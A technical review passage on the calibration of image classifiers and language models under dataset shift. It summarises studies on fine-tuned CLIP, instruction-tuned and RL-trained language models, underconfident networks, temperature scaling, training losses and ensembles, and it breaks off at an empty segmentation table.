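CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on a specific task is often too low, so developers fine-tune it. In *Towards Calibrated Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2023), Oh, Lim and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP network on ImageNet in several ways and tested it on five natural shifts: ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A, sketches, and ObjectNet.

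| CLIP ViT-B/16 | Accuracy on ImageNet (%) | Accuracy on shifts (%) | ECE on ImageNet | ECE on shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3 | 58.4 | 0.057 | 0.074 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 81.5 | 57.5 | 0.088 | 0.219 |
| New final layer first, then the whole network | 82.5 | 59.9 | 0.051 | 0.147 |
| Lipsum-FT | 83.3 | 61.0 | 0.038 | 0.091 |
| CaRot | 83.1 | 62.6 | 0.047 | 0.079 |

Standard fine-tuning raised ImageNet accuracy by 13 points. On the shifted sets, it barely changed accuracy and tripled the calibration error. Training with negative log-likelihood (NLL) made the network more confident about all images, but more accurate only on those that resembled the training photographs.

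The simplest fix is WiSE-FT, which averages the fine-tuned weights with CLIP's original weights. On the shifted sets, it reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of standard fine-tuning from 0.219 to 0.121 and raised accuracy to 62.4%, without lowering accuracy on ImageNet. Fitting a temperature on ImageNet instead reduced the ECE of standard fine-tuning to 0.126. But temperature scaling made the two best methods worse on the shifted sets, raising the ECE of Lipsum-FT from 0.091 to 0.100 and that of CaRot from 0.079 to 0.093.

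CaRot is Oh and colleagues' own method. It fine-tunes with the caption-matching loss that CLIP learned from and adds two terms. One keeps the image features from becoming redundant. The other, self-distillation, trains the network to agree with a slowly updated average of its own earlier weights, whose predictions serve as soft labels. The design rests on a theorem of this form:

$$\text{error}_{\text{target}} \le \text{error}_{\text{source}} + \frac{d}{\sigma_{\min}} + \Delta + \text{sampling term}$$

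Here the errors are squared calibration errors, d is the number of features, σ_min is the smallest singular value of the covariance matrix of the normalised features, and Δ is the smallest joint error of any single predictor on source and target. Redundant features make σ_min small. However, the bound guarantees nothing, because the error on the left cannot exceed 1 and the second term is at least d. This is because each normalised feature has a variance of 1, so σ_min is at most 1.

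The redundancy term had little effect in the experiments. ECE on the shifted sets was 0.184 with the caption-matching loss alone, 0.180 with the redundancy term added, 0.077 with self-distillation added, and 0.079 with both. Stronger self-distillation eventually raised the error on ImageNet while still lowering it slightly on the shifted sets. Other methods that lower confidence have the same trade-off.

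*Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) found that, with temperature scaling, zero-shot CLIP models had better negative log-likelihood than fine-tuned ones on both source and shifted images.

Fine-tuned CLIP can also be given class names that were absent from its fine-tuning data. *Open-Vocabulary Calibration for Fine-tuned CLIP* (2024) documents miscalibration on these new classes and adjusts confidence according to the distance between their text representations and those of the fine-tuning classes. *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2025) instead uses the original CLIP as a reference for the fine-tuned network. This requires no target data, and the same rule also helped when image style changed.

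### Language models as classifiers

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or word fragment. If a prompt lists four answers labelled A to D, the probabilities of those four letters act as the model's softmax output. A base model has been pretrained to predict text and has had no further training. Developers turn it into an assistant by instruction tuning on example responses and by reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses.

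Kadavath and colleagues (2022) and OpenAI's GPT-4 report found that base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that later training made their calibration worse. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) repeated the comparison on six newer models, using questions from MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. They also separated the effect of the training from that of the chat template, the formatting that marks user and assistant text.

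| Model | Accuracy, base → tuned with template (%) | ECE, base | ECE, tuned | ECE, tuned with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 62.8 → 69.1 | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 74.0 → 79.3 | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 67.7 → 73.0 | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 81.4 → 83.2 | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 49.5 → 58.1 | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
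| Gemma 3 (27B) | 73.0 → 74.5 | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, instruction tuning added 0.131 to ECE and the template another 0.027. The paper defines its ECE over all four options, but the figures look like top-label values. A model that is certain of every answer and right 58.1% of the time has an ECE of 0.42 on its chosen answers and 0.21 over all options. The paper reports 0.42 for the tuned Gemma 3 (4B), so this model must be almost certain of nearly every answer.

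Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues attribute the template's effect to what they call ownership bias. They asked the tuned models whether an answer was true, placing the same answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's. On average, the models gave an answer a 0.16 higher probability of being true when it appeared in their own turn. Moving the answer to the user's turn lowered ECE by 0.10 on average without retraining.

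Instruction tuning does not always harm calibration. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) measured models' confidence in labels they wrote out in full when classifying 500 user requests by intent. In eight pairs of base and tuned models, the tuned model was worse calibrated in five and better in three. For Qwen2.5 (3B), ECE fell from 0.220 to 0.085 with tuning. The base version of Llama 3.1 (8B) had an ECE of 0.396 on this task, compared with 0.066 on MMLU. Base models' good calibration therefore depends on the task and the form of the answer, though 500 examples from one dataset are a small basis for ranking models.

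One explanation for the harm from instruction tuning is dataset shift. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) treats the instruction examples as the source and MMLU as the target. On this account, fine-tuning with NLL makes a model overconfident on the target, as it did with CLIP. Label smoothing during instruction tuning reduced calibration error in all the models tested, with a negligible effect on accuracy. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found the same on a version of MMLU in other languages.

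### Reinforcement learning and the answer token

Reinforcement learning on questions with known answers usually pays a reward of 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. This reward is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose that A is the right answer to 70% of the questions that look alike to a model, and B to the other 30%. If the model answers A with probability π, its expected reward is

$$0.7\,\pi + 0.3\,(1-\pi) = 0.3 + 0.4\,\pi$$

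which is highest at π = 1. The expected NLL is lowest at π = 0.7. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves a similar result for whole responses: unless the objective also rewards entropy, the optimum puts all the probability on one correct response.

Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, compared this kind of training with supervised fine-tuning, which minimises the NLL of the correct answer's token. They trained released Qwen3 models on 500 examples of one dataset and also tested them on a second dataset of the same kind. The table gives results for the largest model.

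| ECE (%) of Qwen3 (8B) | Before | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (trained on) | 16.8 | 6.0 | 14.8 |
| OpenBookQA (new) | 7.2 | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation (trained on) | 17.3 | 3.9 | 10.7 |
| XSTest (new) | 15.5 | 6.8 | 13.5 |

Supervised fine-tuning also improved calibration on the new datasets, but the smallest model's ECE was still 11.9% on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe requests, compared with 3.5% on the moderation data it had trained on. Reinforcement learning made the models about three points more accurate than supervised fine-tuning did, but their confidence stayed close to 1, so their ECE fell mainly because they made fewer mistakes. On OpenBookQA, for example, ECE was 4.9% and accuracy was 94%.

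Yaldiz and colleagues attribute the high confidence to the reasoning a model writes before it answers. That reasoning already states the conclusion, so the answer token copies it and gets a probability near 1 whether the reasoning was right or wrong. When they sampled 64 responses to each question, they found no calibrated ones for reinforcement learning to reward. Their method adjusts the probability of the answer token directly during training, which lowered ECE by up to nine points with little loss of accuracy.

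The reward and the training algorithm also affect calibration. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) trained models to predict the probability of chance events. GRPO, a widely used algorithm that Yaldiz and colleagues also used, produced extreme overconfidence because it divides rewards by their standard deviation within a group of responses. Without that step, the models were well calibrated, as were those trained with two other algorithms. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) has the model state a numerical confidence after its reasoning and scores that number with a proper scoring rule, which improved both accuracy and calibration. This calibrates the stated number, but the probability of the answer token can remain close to 1.

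## Models that start out underconfident

Several recent image classifiers are underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs, meaning that they are right more often than their confidence implies. By contrast, the image networks that Guo and colleagues measured in 2017 were overconfident, as language models often are after reinforcement learning. The temperature that corrects an underconfident network is below 1, so it raises confidence, which is often the wrong correction after a dataset shift.

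### Six networks on 97 shifted test sets

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared six trained networks from timm, a public library of image models. The three older designs are ResNet-50, a ViT, and Swin, a transformer that works within small windows of the image. The three newer ones are ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows design ideas from transformers, and BEiT and EVA, transformers that first learned to fill in hidden parts of images. The newer networks and the ViT were pretrained on the full ImageNet collection of about 22,000 classes, while Swin and ResNet-50 learned only from the usual 1,000 classes.

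Hekler and colleagues fitted temperature scaling and three other calibrators on a tenth of the ImageNet validation images. They tested them on the rest and on 97 shifted sets: ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and 95 distorted sets (19 kinds of distortion at five severities).

| Ordinary ImageNet images | Accuracy (%) | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 86.2 | 0.094 | 0.016 |
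| ViT | 81.8 | 0.038 | 0.021 |

ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA were all underconfident on these images. If ConvNeXt was underconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence was about 0.77. The three newer networks were more accurate than the older ones but had higher ECE, including with 25 or 50 bins. Two flexible calibrators, a version of isotonic regression and a method that fits smooth curves, did better than temperature scaling on every network. Temperature scaling had little effect on Swin.

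As the distortions grew more severe, ECE rose for the older networks and fell for the newer ones, although every network became less accurate. On ImageNet-V2, ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer networks and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones. On the much harder ImageNet-A, the older networks became far worse calibrated, while the newer ones hardly changed and ConvNeXt improved slightly.

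### Why scaling backfires

The underconfident two-class network used to illustrate the Criteo result had a fitted temperature of 0.68. In the table, the same network loses accuracy more slowly as the shift grows.

| | Logit gap | Accuracy | Confidence at T = 1 | Error | Confidence at T = 0.68 | Error | T that would calibrate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 1.5 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.68 |
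| Mild shift | 1.4 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.04 | 0.81 |
| Moderate shift | 1.2 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.99 |
| Severe shift | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.09 | 0.79 | 0.17 | 1.84 |

Under the moderate shift, the unscaled network is already calibrated, and the source temperature raises its confidence to 0.85. Shift usually lowers accuracy more than confidence, so a temperature below 1 adds to the calibration error that the shift causes.

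EVA showed the same pattern with smaller numbers. Scaling improved the newer networks' calibration on ordinary images and at severities 1 and 2. At severities 4 and 5, it raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 and 0.034. The other three calibrators also worsened EVA's calibration at these severities, and all four worsened it on ImageNet-V2, a mild shift.

The calibrators reduced ConvNeXt's ECE on ImageNet-V2 but raised it on ImageNet-A, even though the network stayed underconfident under severe shift. Scaling can increase the ECE of an underconfident network if it raises confidence too far. In the example, scaling raises the confidence under moderate shift from 0.77 to 0.85, so it helps only if the accuracy is above the midpoint, 0.81. At an accuracy of 0.79, the network goes from underconfident by 0.02 to overconfident by 0.06.

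After post-hoc calibration, the newer networks still had lower ECE than the older ones, even under severe shift. Post-hoc calibration helped ResNet-50 and the ViT on both ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A, though less on ImageNet-A.

*When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) describes a similar failure on chest X-rays. Two convolutional networks, a ResNet and a DenseNet, were underconfident on CheXpert, the source dataset. The fitted temperatures for collapsed lung and fluid around the lungs were between 0.75 and 0.82. On MIMIC-CXR, a different X-ray dataset, the same temperatures did not consistently improve ECE.

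The study emphasises that scaling also raised confidence on wrong answers, as temperatures below 1 always do. At T = 0.75, the confidence of a mistake rises from 0.80 to 0.86. On the source data, better overall calibration can justify these more confident mistakes. On MIMIC-CXR, the mixed ECE results mean that the hospital gets more confident mistakes without a reliable benefit.

### Two errors that cancel

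The falling ECE of the newer networks is easy to mistake for robustness. Average overconfidence after a shift is the sum of two parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathrm{conf}_t - \mathrm{acc}_t}_{\text{after the shift}} = \underbrace{(\mathrm{conf}_s - \mathrm{acc}_s)}_{\text{before the shift}} + \underbrace{\bigl[(\mathrm{acc}_s - \mathrm{acc}_t) - (\mathrm{conf}_s - \mathrm{conf}_t)\bigr]}_{\text{added by the shift}}$$

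Here conf and acc are average confidence and accuracy, on the source (s) and the target (t). In the moderate shift above, the network's confidence minus accuracy starts at −0.08. Accuracy then falls by 0.13 and confidence by only 0.05, which adds 0.08 and brings the difference to zero. The same changes would leave a network that started out calibrated overconfident by 0.08.

Hekler and colleagues give this explanation themselves, and the effect had been described in 2021 by Minderer and colleagues, who found that the ECE of underconfident EfficientNet-NoisyStudent networks fell as distortions became more severe. After temperature scaling, ECE rose with severity for every model, including these. They concluded that underconfident networks are biased towards one high level of shift and are worse calibrated when the shift is weak or absent.

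Cancellation only partly explains the newer networks' results. Hekler and colleagues also found that shift pushed these networks less towards overconfidence than it pushed the older ones. The newer networks' lower ECE after post-hoc calibration supports this, since calibration removes the initial underconfidence. Part of this advantage may come from their higher accuracy, which leaves less room for overconfidence.

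The two errors cancel to give the right confidence under the moderate shift, which is enough for a user whose inputs always match that shift. But the network would be underconfident on clearer images and overconfident on worse ones, and a single ECE near zero doesn't reveal either problem.

Reliability diagrams at several severities can distinguish a robust network, which stays near the diagonal in all of them, from one that starts out underconfident. In the example, the point is above the diagonal on the source, on it under moderate shift and below it under severe shift. Each kind of distortion also needs its own diagrams, because underconfidence on foggy images can cancel overconfidence on noisy ones. Hekler and colleagues published a separate diagram for each of the 19 distortions at severities 3 and 5.

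Drawing such a diagram for a real target requires labels, but a small random sample is enough to reveal a large change. About 100 labelled images from the moderate shift would be enough to suspect that a scaled confidence of 0.85 is too high for an accuracy of 0.77. Fitting a temperature to the same labels would show the cancellation. If the fitted temperature is 0.68 on the source and about 1 on the target, the unscaled network is calibrated on the target only because the shift offset its initial underconfidence. Even without target labels, a source temperature well below 1 is a reason to distrust a low ECE on a shifted benchmark.

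### Training recipes as a possible cause

Label smoothing is a likely cause of underconfidence. With 1,000 classes and ε = 0.1, a network that reproduces the smoothed labels has a confidence of about 0.90 on easy images that it almost never misclassifies, so it is underconfident on those images by nearly 0.10. A temperature of 0.8 would raise that confidence to 0.99. Mixup also lowers confidence, and so may CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes the labels in proportion to the area.

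*A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022), *BEiT* (2021) and *EVA-02* (2023) give the recipes for three of the networks, and *Searching the Search Space of Vision Transformer* (2021) gives the recipe for the version of Swin that Hekler and colleagues used.

| Network | Label smoothing | Mixup and CutMix |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt (newer) | 0.1 in pretraining and fine-tuning | Both in pretraining, neither in fine-tuning |
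| BEiT (newer) | 0.1 in fine-tuning | Both in fine-tuning |
| EVA (newer) | 0.1 in fine-tuning | Neither in fine-tuning |
| Swin (older) | 0.1 | Not among the listed settings |

The match for EVA is uncertain because Hekler and colleagues cite the original *EVA* (2022), but the small network they describe fits the EVA-02 recipe better. The original recipe used even more label smoothing, 0.3 in the last stage of fine-tuning. BEiT's settings are for fine-tuning directly on the 1,000 classes, whereas the network in the comparison was first fine-tuned on the larger collection.

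All three underconfident networks used label smoothing, but so did Swin, which belongs to the older group, so smoothing alone cannot explain the difference. Mixup and CutMix cannot explain it either if EVA was trained without them. The ResNet-50's recipe is also unclear, because timm offers several versions. One strong version used label smoothing, mixup and CutMix, according to *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025).

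The underconfidence may come from combining label smoothing with pretraining on the larger collection. ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA had both, while Swin had only the smoothing. Pretraining could make a network right more often on images for which smoothing limits its confidence. Nobody has tested this on these six networks. Hekler and colleagues name architecture, pretraining data, augmentation and regularisation as possible causes, and say that separating them would take large-scale training runs that change one ingredient at a time.

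Minderer and colleagues tested the effect of label smoothing alone by training networks on ImageNet with different amounts of it and evaluating them on ImageNet-C. Before temperature scaling, a network trained with smoothing had the lowest ECE, and the best amount of smoothing depended on the severity of the distortion. After scaling, the network trained without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every severity. Label smoothing can therefore produce the pattern seen in ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, though other factors may also have contributed to it in those models.

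### Accuracy and calibration in conflict

Hekler and colleagues say their ImageNet results contradict the 2021 survey, in which the newest networks were both more accurate and better calibrated than earlier ones. In their own comparison, higher accuracy came with higher ECE.

The conflict nearly disappears after temperature scaling. ConvNeXt then has an ECE of 0.016 and the ViT 0.021, so the more accurate network is also slightly better calibrated. Most of ConvNeXt's miscalibration came from low average confidence, which a single temperature can correct on source data. Minderer and colleagues preferred to compare networks after scaling because average overconfidence or underconfidence can hide the other differences between model families.

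Six networks, one of each design, are also a small sample for a general claim about accuracy. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) found that a ConvNeXt trained on labelled images was better calibrated than a similarly trained ViT on ImageNet and about as well calibrated on ImageNet-R. But Hekler and colleagues found that ConvNeXt's ECE on ImageNet was more than twice the ViT's. The networks in the two studies have the same names but may have been trained differently. The 2023 study also found its supervised ConvNeXt and ViT slightly underconfident and its CLIP models overconfident, so not all recent image models are underconfident.

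### Medical images

Hekler and colleagues then fine-tuned ResNet, ConvNeXt, ViT and BEiT on four medical datasets: 780 breast ultrasound images, 10,015 photographs of skin lesions, 109,309 retinal scans and 5,586 chest X-rays of children. For each dataset, they first trained a new final layer and then the whole network, with smaller learning rates for the early layers.

The two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers on all four datasets. Hekler and colleagues suggest that convolutions suit medical images because they detect local patterns, such as edges and textures, at several scales, but they did not test this. The smallest dataset, with 780 ultrasound images, is weak evidence. If a fifth of the images served as test data, each of 15 bins would hold about ten on average, and a perfectly calibrated network with an accuracy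 of 0.9 would have an ECE of about 0.07 by chance.

Post-hoc calibration worked about as well on the skin images as on ImageNet but helped less on the other three datasets. More flexible calibrators had done better on ImageNet, but temperature scaling and a close variant were the most reliable methods on the medical datasets, probably because most of these datasets have few held-out images for fitting.

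Hekler and colleagues tested shift by applying 15 distortions at five severities to the skin images, including some specific to skin imaging, such as black corners and writing on the picture. ECE rose with the error rate for all four networks, including ConvNeXt and BEiT, whose ECE had fallen under shift on ImageNet. Hekler and colleagues conclude that the ImageNet behaviour comes from training, especially pretraining on large amounts of similar data, and is not built into the architectures. The skin-image test supports this, since the same architectures behaved differently after a different fine-tuning procedure, but the images and the number of classes also changed.

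Medical classifiers can also start out underconfident. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) fitted temperatures averaging 0.62 for two networks that classify brain tumours in MRI scans, which reduced their ECE from about 0.07 to about 0.02. The test scans were like those used in training, so these results do not show whether the same temperature would work at another hospital.

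Hekler and colleagues recommend ConvNeXt with temperature scaling when reliable confidence matters. On the distorted skin images, ConvNeXt had the highest accuracy and the lowest ECE of the four networks. But on ImageNet-A its ECE was low without scaling, and scaling raised it. A hospital that follows the recommendation has to choose a temperature before it knows how far its scans will differ from the source data.

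## The remedies compared on natural shifts

Most studies that recommend a remedy tested it on blurred and noisy photographs, or tested only one kind of remedy. Roschewitz and colleagues compared post-hoc calibrators, training losses, pretraining and ensembles on the same eight tasks, where the shifts come from new hospitals, scanners, places and image styles.

### Eight tasks and 420 networks

| Task | Classes | Source | Target |
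|---|---|---|---|
| Living17: photographs of living things | 17 | Some subgroups of each class | Other subgroups of the same classes |
| Entity30: photographs of animals and objects | 30 | Some subgroups of each class | Other subgroups of the same classes |
| iCam: animals photographed by fixed cameras | 182 | One set of places | Other places |
| DomainNet: everyday things | 345 | Photographs | Clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, sketches |
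| CameLyon: tissue samples | 2 | Hospitals 1 to 3 | Hospitals 4 and 5, which stain tissue differently |
| Chest X-rays: any finding or none | 2 | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR |
| Retinal photographs: diabetic eye disease | 5 | EyePACS | Messidor and Aptos, from other countries |
| EMBED: breast density in mammograms | 4 | One scanner model | Five other scanners, and another image type from the first |

For each task they trained six architectures from random weights, including ResNets, a ViT and a ConvNeXt. They also fine-tuned four foundation models, large networks pretrained for reuse on many tasks: DINOv2, CLIP, SigLIP and MAE. For the four medical tasks they added a fifth, BioMedCLIP, pretrained on biomedical images with captions. They trained every network five times, once each with NLL, label smoothing, the entropy penalty, focal loss, and label smoothing combined with the entropy penalty.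 This produced 240 networks trained from scratch and 180 fine-tuned ones.

The study then applied ten post-hoc calibrators. The basic methods were temperature scaling, isotonic regression, a combination of the two, and energy-based calibration. Each was fitted once on source images alone and once on source images plus some unrelated photographs of textures. Density-aware calibration was added to several of these. No calibrator used target inputs, so the study does not test importance weighting or label-shift correction, although class frequencies change in four of the tasks.

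Roschewitz and colleagues also report the Brier score, which is a useful check on ECE for the smallest test sets. One mammography target has 498 images. With 15 equally filled bins, a perfectly calibrated network with an accuracy near 0.8 would have an ECE of about 0.055 on that set by chance.

### Pretrained weights

The fine-tuned foundation models were better calibrated under shift than the networks trained from scratch, whichever calibrator was used. Roschewitz and colleagues used a strong baseline for this comparison, networks trained from scratch with NLL and then corrected by energy-based calibration with texture images. The advantage was larger in Brier score than in ECE, so part of it comes from higher accuracy. Post-hoc calibration with texture images still improved the fine-tuned networks considerably.

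Foundation models are usually larger, which could have explained the result, so Roschewitz and colleagues compared DINOv2's ViT-Base with a ViT-Base of the same size trained from scratch. The pretrained model was better calibrated. Among the networks trained from scratch, calibration tended to get worse with size. In the 2021 survey by Minderer and colleagues, by contrast, larger networks lost calibration more slowly as distortions grew, but most of those networks were pretrained.

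The images a network was pretrained on may matter as much for calibration as whether it was pretrained at all. The satellite study by Lehmann and colleagues compared eight networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images, seven pretrained on ordinary photographs, and a baseline of random filters with no pretraining. All had a linear classifier on top of frozen weights. The table gives their average ECE on four classification datasets.

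| Pretraining | Clean | Cloud, severity 3 | Cloud, severity 5 | Sensor noise, severity 3 | Motion blur, severity 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite or aerial images | 0.034 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| Ordinary photographs | 0.038 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| None (random filters) | 0.039 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.17 |

Both kinds of pretraining beat random filters under cloud and noise, which agrees with Roschewitz and colleagues. But the specialised networks had a higher ECE than the general ones at every severity of every distortion, even though the two groups were almost equally accurate and equally well calibrated on clean images.

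Lehmann and colleagues suggest a mechanism based on how little the specialised networks' internal representations changed when images were distorted. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, clean and distorted images scored 0.82 for these networks and 0.61 for the general ones. A linear classifier that receives nearly the same representation will report nearly the same confidence, even if the distortion has removed the information it needs to be right. Predictions that were confident and wrong on strongly displaced images made up 14% of the total for the specialised networks and 6% for the general ones. The evidence is only a correlation, and it does not fit one network, Panopticon, whose representations changed little but which was the least overconfident of all. The two groups also differ in architecture, size and training recipe. For example, general networks are often trained on blurred and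 recoloured images.

Calibration on clean images did not help in choosing among these networks. Ranking them by ECE on clean images and by ECE under cloud at severity 3 gave a Kendall's τ of 0.07, where 1 means the two rankings agree and about 0 means they are unrelated. Ovadia and colleagues had reached the same conclusion for methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

### Texture images and post-hoc calibration

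For single networks, fitting the calibrator with texture images mattered more than the choice of calibrator. Calibrators fitted this way had the best ECE and Brier score under shift on all eight tasks, regardless of the training loss. Temperature scaling with texture images was the most consistent method for networks trained from scratch, and it did at least as well as energy-based calibration.

Kim and Kwon reported that energy-based calibration beat many other post-hoc methods on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, but those other methods did not use the texture images. When they do, Roschewitz and colleagues detected no added benefit from the energy formula.

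The texture photographs did not have to resemble the task's images to help. They helped with both animal pictures and mammograms, although they look much less like mammograms. This makes sense if they mainly raise the temperature, since any image on which a network is confident for no good reason will do that.

The significance test ranked every combination of loss and calibrator on each of 48 pairs of architecture and dataset. Calibrators with access to texture images differed significantly from those without, but calibrators with the same access did not differ significantly from one another. The 48 pairs are weaker evidence than 48 independent results would be, because each group of six networks was trained on the same images.

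The chosen number of texture images may also not suit other tasks. Roschewitz and colleagues settled on 10% of the size of the calibration set because, for most calibrators and datasets, no other proportion did better on both source and shifted images. Finding this required labels for the shifted images. The best proportion varied between the eight tasks, and a developer without such labels can't check whether 10% suits a new one.

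Density-aware calibration improved calibration substantially on mammograms, had little effect on Living17, Entity30 and chest X-rays, and made some calibrators worse under shift on the tissue samples. Its results were better on the corruption benchmarks. Combining isotonic regression with temperature scaling tended to lower balanced accuracy, the average of the per-class accuracies. The other basic calibrators don't affect it because they leave the predicted class unchanged.

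Without extra images, a source-fitted temperature did as little for the satellite networks as it had in 2019. Averaged over the 16 networks of Lehmann and colleagues, temperature scaling lowered ECE by 0.003 under the lightest cloud, but raised it by 0.006 at severity 3 and by 0.010 at severity 5, where it made ten networks worse. Average NLL still improved by 0.31 at severity 5, but nearly all of this came from one network, Prithvi, whose NLL fell by 4.9. The other 15 changed by an average of −0.006. The largest increase in ECE, 0.083, was for a Swin transformer that had been the best calibrated network under heavier cloud. It was probably underconfident on clean images, so scaling made it more confident.

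### Training losses

Roschewitz and colleagues found that on natural shifts, no training loss consistently beat plain NLL after they applied a post-hoc calibrator. Karandikar and colleagues had earlier concluded from shifted versions of CIFAR and ImageNet that training for calibration works better under shift than NLL followed by temperature scaling. The results on natural shifts do not support this as a general rule, though the comparison did not include Karandikar and colleagues' soft objectives.

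Without post-hoc calibration, networks trained from scratch with both label smoothing and the entropy penalty had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks and the lowest Brier score on six. On Living17 and Entity30, their ECE was half that of networks trained with NLL. All the losses gave similar balanced accuracy. The uncorrected outputs of the networks trained with the combined loss did not differ significantly from those of any calibrator fitted with texture images. Among fine-tuned foundation models, the combined loss was the best uncorrected option on six of eight tasks.

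Roschewitz and colleagues stress that neither ingredient did as well alone. That may only be a matter of strength. They fixed the smoothing at ε = 0.05 and the entropy penalty at β = 0.1 for all tasks, so the combined loss lowers confidence more than either part does. With K classes and a smoothed target of q for the correct class, the combined loss is lowest at the probability p for which

$$q - p = \beta\,p(1-p)\,\Delta, \qquad \Delta = \ln\frac{(K-1)\,p}{1-p}$$

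For the 17 classes of Living17, q is 0.953 and p is about 0.91. The entropy penalty alone would allow a confidence above 0.999, and smoothing alone would allow 0.95. Smoothing with ε = 0.094 would also give 0.91, but the comparison doesn't include a network trained that way, so these results can't show whether stronger smoothing alone would do as well as the combination.

Roschewitz and colleagues fixed each loss's strength at the value that gave the best average calibration on source data, because a developer cannot tune on target data that is not yet available. A loss may therefore look poor on a task because its strength was wrong for that task.

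### The cost on source data

Remedies that improved calibration under shift often worsened it on source data. This happened on five tasks (Living17, Entity30, CameLyon, chest X-rays and retinal photographs) and was clearest for calibrators fitted with texture images. It happens because these calibrators cannot reliably distinguish source from shifted inputs, so they lower confidence on both.

Whether adding texture images helps overall depends on how many inputs are shifted. In the earlier two-class example, adding one texture image for every ten source images raised the error on source images from 0 to 0.02 and lowered the error on shifted images from 0.14 to 0.11. If the user weights the two errors by how often each kind of image occurs, the texture images help only when nearly half of the images are shifted.

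Roschewitz and colleagues average calibration on source and shifted data with equal weight. By that average, temperature scaling with texture images was the best method for fine-tuned models on six of the eight tasks. A clinic that installs a classifier trained elsewhere sees only shifted scans, so it can accept worse calibration on the source data. A clinic that uses a classifier on its own scanner and only occasionally receives outside scans would probably do better without the texture images.

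### When to calibrate an ensemble

Roschewitz and colleagues built each ensemble from three randomly chosen networks they had already trained, so its members could differ in architecture or start from different foundation models. Under shift, ensembles were better calibrated than their members were on average, whatever the calibration strategy, and the difference was larger in Brier score. Ensembles of fine-tuned models were much better calibrated than ensembles of models trained from scratch.

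Fitting a temperature to each ensemble member before averaging gave lower ECE under shift, and fitting one temperature after averaging gave lower ECE on source data for Living17, Entity30, mammograms, retinal photographs and chest X-rays. For users who care mainly about shifted inputs, the result under shift reverses Rahaman and Thiery's advice to average first.

Texture images helped single networks but often made ensembles worse. On retinal photographs, mammograms and tissue samples, they raised the ensemble's error under shift and did more harm on source data.

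An invented two-class example reproduces all three results. It uses an ensemble of three networks, each of which behaves like the one in the earlier example. The ensemble is right on 93% of source images and 76% of shifted ones. Disagreement among the networks lowers the ensemble's confidence by about 0.02 on source images and 0.07 or 0.08 on shifted ones.

| Procedure | Confidence on source images (accuracy 0.93) | Confidence on shifted images (accuracy 0.76) |
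|---|---|---|
| Calibrate members, then average | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Average, then fit one temperature | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Calibrate members with texture images, then average | 0.86 | 0.74 |

Averaging calibrated members leaves the ensemble underconfident on source images, and the shift then brings its confidence closer to its accuracy. The good result in the first row therefore depends on two errors cancelling, the ensemble's underconfidence and the overconfidence caused by the shift, as with the underconfident networks of 2025. Fitting a temperature afterwards removes the underconfidence, and with it the protection against overconfidence under shift. Texture images lower the ensemble's confidence further when it was already low enough.

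The ensembles of Lehmann and colleagues, whose five members shared one frozen network, reduced calibration error much less. For the 15 networks tested this way, average ECE fell by 0.024 at cloud severity 3 and 0.034 at severity 5, about 7% of the error in both cases. Three networks accounted for nine tenths of the reduction at severity 5. These figures may overstate the benefit of averaging, because the ensemble members and the single classifier used different training algorithms.

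The study by Roschewitz and colleagues does not show how much a larger ensemble would add. By the formula given earlier, three independent members would give about two thirds of the largest possible improvement in Brier score. The ensembles within a task also overlap heavily, because six architectures allow only 20 sets of three and four foundation models allow only four.

### Labelling every pixel

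The corruption results also hold for semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class, such as "road" or "pedestrian", to every pixel and reports a confidence for each. In *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026), Kirscher, Kahl and colleagues trained five networks on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, and tested them on clean and corrupted images.

| | ECE, clean | ECE, mild corruption | ECE, strong corruption | Dice, strong corruption (%) |
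|---|---|---|---|---|
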